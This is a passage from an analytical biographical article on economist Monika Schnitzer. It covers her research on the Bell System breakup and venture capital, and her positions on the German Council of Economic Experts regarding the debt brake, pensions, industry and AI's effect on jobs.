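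Many people feared that the breakup of the Bell System would ruin Bell Labs. To estimate how much Bell would have patented as a single company, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a "synthetic Bell", a weighted average of other firms whose earlier patenting resembled Bell's. IBM made up 49 percent of it, Kodak 40 percent and General Electric 11 percent. Compared with this average, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent, but about 16 more that ranked among the most cited in their field.

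The estimated drop may be too large. The government abandoned its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the settlement with AT&T, and the end of that case could have encouraged IBM to do more research. The later citations are also limited evidence of what happened to the laboratory, because they cannot show whether Bell Labs gave up long-term research that would have produced useful results decades later.

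The estimate for the industry would overstate the national gain if the break-up drew engineers and money into telecommunications from neighbouring fields, because patenting in the control group would then have fallen. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase in patenting, of about 15 percent, in oil technologies after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. That makes a coincidence less likely, but a shift of resources between fields could have affected this comparison too.

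The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston argued in 2003 that regulators could have brought competition to long-distance calls by requiring equal access, without breaking up AT&T. Watzinger and Schnitzer cannot refute this with their patent data, because the settlement imposed separation and equal access together. They reply that regulators had tried for decades to open Bell's markets, and that innovation rose only after the break-up. This is a reasonable argument against relying on weak rules, but it is less persuasive against a strict access rule, which the United States had never properly tried on its own.

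They have been cautious about applying the result elsewhere. In a 2023 article for ProMarket, a competition policy website run by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, they wrote that a break-up can be enormously costly. In their view, a government should order one only if the benefits are substantial and cheaper measures cannot achieve them.

### Venture capital and fuel taxes

In *Measuring the Spillovers of Venture Capital* (2022), Schnitzer and Watzinger studied how companies' patenting was related to venture capital investment in start-ups working on similar technologies. They found that the spillovers from this investment to other companies' patenting were on average about nine times as large as those from established firms' research spending. Such spillovers are an argument for public support, because investors do not receive the full benefit of what they finance. However, venture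 capitalists look for fields where they expect many inventions, and other companies would have patented more in those fields anyway. This effect is difficult to remove completely, so the exact ratio is less certain than the finding that start-ups' knowledge spreads.

Schnitzer has also studied competition at filling stations. In July 2020 Germany cut value-added tax from 19 to 16 percent for six months. The full cut would have made a €1.20 litre of fuel about 3 cents cheaper. Felix Montag, Alina Sagimuldina and Schnitzer compared German prices with those in France, which had no such tax cut, and found that German stations passed on much of the cut but not all of it, and more for diesel than for petrol. Their explanation was that diesel drivers tend to drive longer distances and so have more reason to compare prices, which forces stations to compete for them. In a later article for ProMarket,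 written with Robin Mamrak, they argued that a tax change meant to influence consumption will fail if buyers do not know how prices differ between sellers. The fuel data support the link between information and prices, but drivers who compare prices may also differ from other drivers in other ways.

### Digital platforms

Schnitzer had already worked on rules for platforms in the Competition Law 4.0 commission, and has since co-written policy papers for a Yale University project on the digital economy. Platforms most resemble Bell when they control access to customers. A phone maker's app store, for example, can keep a rival's product from buyers, much as Bell's local networks did. The telephone evidence therefore supports rules that guarantee access, such as the EU Digital Markets Act's requirements that large platforms let other companies' services work with their own. It also suggests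 that sharing technology or data will achieve little if the platform can still keep rivals from users.

The same evidence is less encouraging about enforcement. In their 2023 article, Watzinger and Schnitzer presented the Digital Markets Act as the kind of rule often preferred in competition law to a costly break-up. But Bell kept its hold on the equipment market through decades of regulation. Schnitzer has also co-written an article on how the European Commission can enforce the act effectively. The patent studies did not examine regulators' staff, powers or access to information, so any such proposal needs its own arguments about them.

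Her work on the US case against Google draws on research into how people respond to default settings. Google paid Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, the one a browser uses unless the user changes it. Schnitzer and her co-authors reviewed the research and proposed changes to both Google's conduct and its structure. Many people keep a default out of habit or because they never think about it. The case against default payments depends on this behavior because anyone can change a search engine in a few clicks. Bell's history provides no evidence of it, since Bell's customers could not attach a rival's telephone at all.

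In September 2025 the US court banned Google's exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue to pay for default placement. If the Bell studies are a guide, the shared data will help competitors in search only if they can also win users, which default payments make harder.

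## Advice and public positions on the Council of Economic Experts

Schnitzer joined the Council in April 2020. Most of the questions she has dealt with there, such as energy supply, public debt and pensions, are not closely related to her own research. She speaks about them both as chair of a group whose members often disagree and as an economist with her own views, and German newspapers do not always distinguish between the two.

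### How the Council works

Under a 1963 law, the federal president appoints the council's five members for five years on the government's proposal, and can reappoint them. One seat comes up for appointment every March. By custom, the trade unions have a say over one seat and the employers over another. Members may not sit in a government or parliament or represent a business association or a union.

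The Council's legal mandate is to examine how Germany can combine stable prices, high employment, balanced foreign trade and steady growth. It should point out undesirable developments and ways to avoid them, but may not recommend specific economic or social policy measures. The Council has long interpreted this ban loosely and leaves little doubt in its reports about which options it prefers.

A Council decision needs three of the five members' votes. Members who disagree can explain why in the report, under the heading "Eine andere Meinung" ("a different opinion"). A "Council finding" may therefore be the view of only three or four economists.

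The Council's members elect a chair from among themselves for a three-year term. They elected Schnitzer in October 2022, as the Council announced in *Monika Schnitzer appointed as new chair of the GCEE*, and later re-elected her for a second term, which runs until autumn 2028 if she remains a member that long. Her current colleagues are Veronika Grimm, Achim Truger, Martin Werding and Gabriel Felbermayr. Felbermayr replaced Ulrike Malmendier in March 2026. His term runs until the end of February 2031, according to the Council's Spring Report, *Frühjahrsgutachten 2026* (2026).

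### Russian energy

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, German politicians and economists debated whether the country could immediately stop buying Russian energy. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas the year before. Schnitzer and the other members examined the effects of a sudden stop in a working paper with the Council's staff. A separate group around the economist Rüdiger Bachmann produced the best-known estimate, a loss of 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP. The size of the loss depended on how easily factories could switch to other fuels or import the products they could no longer make.

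Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such calculations irresponsible, and industry warned that a shortage of basic chemicals would stop production far beyond the chemical industry. Russia itself stopped deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline at the end of August. Germany got through the winter without rationing gas, and its economy still grew in 2022, which counts against the most alarming forecasts. But the supply had fallen in stages, Germany had time to fill its storage tanks and the winter was mild, so nobody knows what an embargo in April would have cost.

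The first Annual Report under Schnitzer's chairmanship, in November 2022, dealt with who should pay for the energy crisis. Because the government's energy subsidies also went to households that did not need them, the Council suggested a temporary rise in the top income tax rate or a temporary levy on high earners. Finance minister Christian Lindner, whose party had promised not to raise taxes, rejected both ideas.

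### The debt brake and borrowed money

Germany's constitutional debt brake limited the federal government's structural deficit, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, to 0.35 percent of GDP. In January 2024 the Council proposed tying this limit to the level of public debt: 1 percent of GDP if debt was below 60 percent of GDP, 0.5 percent if it was between 60 and 90 percent, and 0.35 percent above that. It also wanted the limit to return in steps after an emergency, because a sudden return forces the government to cut spending while the economy is still weak.

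Some simple arithmetic shows why the Council thought the old limit too strict. If a government runs a deficit of d percent of GDP every year and GDP in current prices grows at a rate g, the debt ratio eventually settles at

d × (1 + g) / g

With growth of 3 percent, a deficit of 0.35 percent of GDP leads to debt of about 12 percent of GDP, and a deficit of 1 percent leads to about 34 percent. Emergencies would raise both figures, but a country can safely carry much more debt than 12 percent of GDP.

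In March 2025 parliament went much further than the Council had proposed. It exempted defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from the debt brake and created a €500 billion special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality.

At an event of the IMK, a research institute close to the trade unions, Schnitzer presented slides marked as her personal opinion, *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse* (Schnitzer, 2026). She argued that politicians favour today's voters, so they borrow too much and invest too little of the money, and that the debt brake restrains borrowing but does nothing for investment. In the newspaper interview *If we continue as before, we will lose our prosperity*, Belser and Fischer (2025) asked her whether the government should have cut other spending instead of borrowing. She replied that past governments had always started their cuts with investment, and that the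 backlog in defence and infrastructure was far larger than any possible savings elsewhere.

Borrowing for investment only works if the investment is additional. If the government pays for a €1 billion bridge from the special fund instead of its ordinary budget, Germany gets no extra bridge, and the government has €1 billion to spend on something else, such as a transfer to the pension system. The Council found in *Perspektiven für morgen schaffen* (2025), the press release for that year's Annual Report, that the fund would raise growth much more if all of the money went to additional investment. The chapter on the subject, *Zusätzlichkeit und Investitionsorientierung des Sondervermögens verbessern* (2025), which includes a dissent, criticised the federal plans as poorly targeted and the rules for the states as weak.

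Schnitzer's slides include a Council comparison of four ways to protect spending on the future:

| Option | Does it allow more borrowing? | Does it keep such spending steady? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of the budget | No | Yes | Rigid |
| Special fund | Only if the fund may borrow | Yes, if it has its own revenue | With borrowing, governments may move existing investment into it |
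| Public companies | Yes, with reservations | Yes, with reservations | Lack of transparency, legal risks |
| "Golden rule" that exempts investment from the debt limit | Yes, with reservations | Yes | May free money for consumption; debt can grow without limit unless the rule has a cap |

Schnitzer wants a transport fund with revenue from the ordinary budget, and minimum budget shares for education and defence. She would shrink the defence exemption step by step and raise the general deficit limit when debt is low. The plan is coherent, but with fixed shares for defence, education and transport, any savings would have to come from other spending. Much of that is social spending, which German governments find hardest to cut.

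Supporters of a strict debt brake reject Schnitzer's starting point. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025), a pro-market foundation, argued that governments had never lacked money, only the will to put investment and reform first, and that a further reform should tighten the rule. Grimm took a position between the two in a statement to the Bundestag on the 2025 amendments. She accepted that Germany lacked room in its budget in the short term, but attributed this partly to politicians who saw too many drawbacks in moving money from one purpose to another. The foundation and Schnitzer are closer on defence. The foundation wants to finance it with little or no new debt in the medium term, and Schnitzer also wants to bring it back into the ordinary budget.

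By late 2026, the Council was more worried about too much borrowing than too little. In its Annual Report of 11 November, summarised in Xinhua's *German economic advisers raise 2026 growth forecast, warn of fiscal risks* (2026), the Council forecast growth of 1.3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027, but expected revenue to fall well short of the government's spending plans. Schnitzer told the press that the government had to limit the rise in federal spending. She said that unless it scaled back the defence exemption, public debt could approach 100 percent of GDP by 2040, up from 63.4 percent in mid-2026.

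For that to happen, federal, state and local governments and the social insurance funds would together have to run very large deficits, averaging about 5 percent of GDP if GDP in current prices grows by 3 percent a year. The projection assumes that politicians do nothing for fourteen years, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast. The Council's short-term forecasts can also change quickly. In May, after the Iran war pushed up energy prices, it had expected growth of only 0.5 percent in 2026.

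The report offers several ways to close the gap. Euronews' *Wirtschaftsweise schlagen Alarm* (2026) mentions cuts in social benefits and possible tax rises. The Bundestag's short notice *Sachverständigenrat legt Jahresgutachten 2026/27 vor* (2026) describes savings and unpopular reforms as unavoidable.

Critics on the left attacked the report at once. In *Sachverständige oder schwäbische Hausfrauen?*, Flassbeck (2026), an economist and former state secretary in the finance ministry, compared the Council to thrifty Swabian housewives and complained that it demanded saving without any macroeconomics. He has long argued that if households and companies save, somebody else has to borrow, or demand will fall. This is a serious objection to sudden cuts in a weak economy, but it is less convincing against a gradual correction over many years, especially when the Council expects inflation of 3.3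 percent in 2027.

Truger is the member whom the unions support, but he disagreed with Flassbeck. In *Wirtschaftsweiser Truger*, Truger (2026) defended the report as progress and blamed the gap mainly on the huge expansion of debt-financed defence spending. The government may borrow for defence outside the debt brake, but it has to pay the interest from its ordinary budget, which leaves less for other spending.

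### Pensions and the retirement age

Social contributions for pensions, health, care and unemployment take a little over 42 percent of wages up to a ceiling, split between employers and employees. In *Sozialversicherungen reformieren, Anstieg der Beitragssätze dämpfen* (2026), the press release for its Spring Report, the Council projected that the rate would rise to almost 50 percent by 2040 under current law and warned that higher contributions would slow growth. For health insurance, it wanted to slow the rise in spending before looking for new revenue.

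The ageing population is putting pressure on pensions. In an invented example, 100 workers support 50 pensioners, and each pension equals 48 percent of the average wage. The pensions then cost 24 percent of wages. If the number of pensioners rises to 60, the cost rises to almost 29 percent. If five of the 60 stay at work instead, it falls to about 25 percent, because each of them pays in and draws nothing. This is why economists like a later retirement age so much.

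In November 2023, the Council proposed linking the retirement age to life expectancy once it reaches 67 in 2031. The Council expected this to raise the retirement age by about half a year every decade, to 68 in 2051 and 69 in 2071.

Schnitzer has also defended a higher retirement age in her own name. In the interview with Belser and Fischer, she called it a mistake to fix the pension level at 48 percent and said it would be better to raise the retirement age and limit early retirement than to give tax breaks to pensioners who keep working. She also considered the planned increase in mothers' pensions unnecessary. She called it a fallacy to hope that growth, redistribution and immigration alone could solve the problem.

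In 2024, Schnitzer caused an outcry by proposing to replace the widow's pension for future cases. Couples would instead divide the pension rights they earn during marriage. She argued that the existing system discourages some spouses from taking a job and makes single people help fund pensions for other people's partners. The VdK, a large welfare association, objected that many women depend on a widow's pension because they brought up children or cared for relatives.

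Unions and many Social Democrats make a similar argument about the retirement age. They say that a roofer who cannot work until 67 will not work until 68 either, and will just receive a smaller pension. This is a good reason for special rules for people in poor health, but it applies much less to office workers who retire early in good health, and most of the savings would have to come from people like them.

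### Cars and steel

In 2022 the economics ministry put Schnitzer in charge of an expert group on the transformation of the car industry. She argues that the government should help workers change jobs but should not try to preserve the industry as it is.

Schnitzer opposes delaying the phase-out of combustion engines. She told Belser and Fischer that a delay would devalue the heavy investment manufacturers have already made in electric cars. It would also confuse buyers, who put off a purchase when they do not know which technology will prevail. As evidence she mentioned France, where sales of all cars, including those with combustion engines, fell after the government ended subsidies for electric ones. This is weak evidence because car sales fall for many reasons.

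Schnitzer's interviewers objected that Germany's advantage still lies in the combustion engine. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and much of the industry also want more flexibility, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed softening the planned 2035 ban on new combustion-engine cars. The disagreement is largely about how fast buyers will switch to electric cars. A delay encourages carmakers to keep relying on a shrinking market if buyers switch quickly, but a fixed date could make Germany lose sales it might have kept for years if they switch slowly.

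Schnitzer argues that green steel, made with hydrogen instead of coal, is too expensive to keep production and employment at today's level, and that China is selling subsidised steel around the world. She is sceptical of import tariffs because governments find them hard to abolish later. She would rather see steelworkers move to the defence industry, which needs similar skills, and has criticised unions for negotiating severance pay and early retirement instead. The steel industry and its union reply that Germany should not depend on imports for a material its arms makers need. Her support for rearmament gives that argument some force, but the argument would justify protecting only certain kinds of steel.

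Schnitzer does not oppose industrial policy. She would fund ten research projects even if only one succeeds, because the returns from that one can pay for the rest. By contrast, a steel plant costs billions, so the government can afford to choose only one and must then see it through.

### The dispute over Veronika Grimm

In early 2024 Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and equipment for power grids, nominated Grimm for its supervisory board. Schnitzer and the three other members asked her to choose between the board and the Council. Grimm refused, and the shareholders elected her that February.

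The other four Council members saw a conflict of interest. Grimm was the Council's specialist on energy, and its advice on power stations, grids or hydrogen could affect Siemens Energy's profits. The federal government had also recently supported the company with billions of euros in guarantees. Even if Grimm's advice did not change, readers might wonder whether it served the company.

Grimm replied that the law allowed her to hold both posts and that she had had this checked beforehand. Earlier Council members had also sat on supervisory boards. She was right about the law, which excludes representatives of business associations but does not mention company boards. This gap is strange, because a single company can gain more from a particular recommendation than a whole association can. Her colleagues had the better argument on the substance, but they could not remove her. The quarrel soon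 reached the newspapers, which also hurt the Council's reputation.

Grimm has remained a member, and the Council now has a *Compliance-Kodex*, a code of conduct, in addition to the law.

### Artificial intelligence

When Belser and Fischer asked Schnitzer how Germany should earn its living in future, she first named the use of AI in industry. German companies make little use of the large amounts of data they have, for example from their factories. She said American companies such as OpenAI were opening offices in Germany partly to collect data, and Germany should be doing that itself. She wants to connect the country's start-ups with its large industrial companies, and thinks the defence industry could use such partnerships to develop protection against drones.

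The proposal fits her earlier work. EFI had expressed concern in 2018 about dominant companies that keep their data to themselves, and the Bell studies found that free technology helped newcomers only where they could reach customers. A partnership with a large manufacturer can give a start-up both data and a first customer. But it can leave the start-up dependent on that manufacturer, which may have little interest in an invention that threatens its products. Schnitzer said in the interview that companies with a successful business model are reluctant to question it.

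Schnitzer is optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In an interview with the news service RND, summarised in osna.fm's *AI & Jobs*, she said that AI could allow a smaller workforce to produce at least as much as before, which would make higher wages possible. She did not expect mass unemployment, because people would still have to manage, interpret and apply what AI produces. Some jobs would disappear, as cashiers' jobs do when shops install self-checkouts, but she did not think every lost job should be mourned, citing the end of coal mining.

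Wages do not necessarily rise as much as output per worker. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units and receive 65 percent of the income. With AI, 90 workers produce 108 units, so output per worker rises by 20 percent. If the workers' share stays at 65 percent, their wages also rise by 20 percent. But if it falls to 55 percent because more of the income goes to the owners of the technology, wages rise by less than 2 percent.

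Schnitzer also thinks young people are in a much stronger bargaining position than the baby boomers were, because there are fewer of them. Germany recorded about 1.36 million births in 1964 and only about 670,000 in 2006. Others are less confident. In *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt*, Lohner (2026) interviewed the labour-market researcher Oliver Schlenker, who said that generative AI could compete with young workers in particular, while older ones could benefit, but still advised beginners not to panic. DIW Berlin's *Künstliche Intelligenz kann Ungleichheiten auf dem Arbeitsmarkt verstärken* (2026) raises the concern that AI may widen inequality at work.

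Schnitzer is talking about the supply of young workers and Schlenker about the demand for them, so each can be right about that side of the market. If a generation is a fifth smaller but companies offer a third fewer jobs for beginners, its members will face more competition for those jobs.

Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt*, describes technical progress as a race in which machines take over some tasks while new tasks appear that people do better. Mercedes-Benz, for instance, opened a factory in 2020 that was 25 percent more efficient than its earlier assembly line and still planned to employ more than 1,500 people there. According to Fersen, this balance lasts only until machines can also do the new tasks more cheaply. The examples of coal mining and self-checkouts do not answer that point, because those machines could not learn the jobs that miners and cashiers moved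 on to. Schnitzer's forecast looks reasonable for the next few years, when Germany will be losing workers to retirement anyway. Her claim that people will always be needed to supervise and interpret the results is much harder to defend, because AI systems are getting better at checking work as well as producing it.
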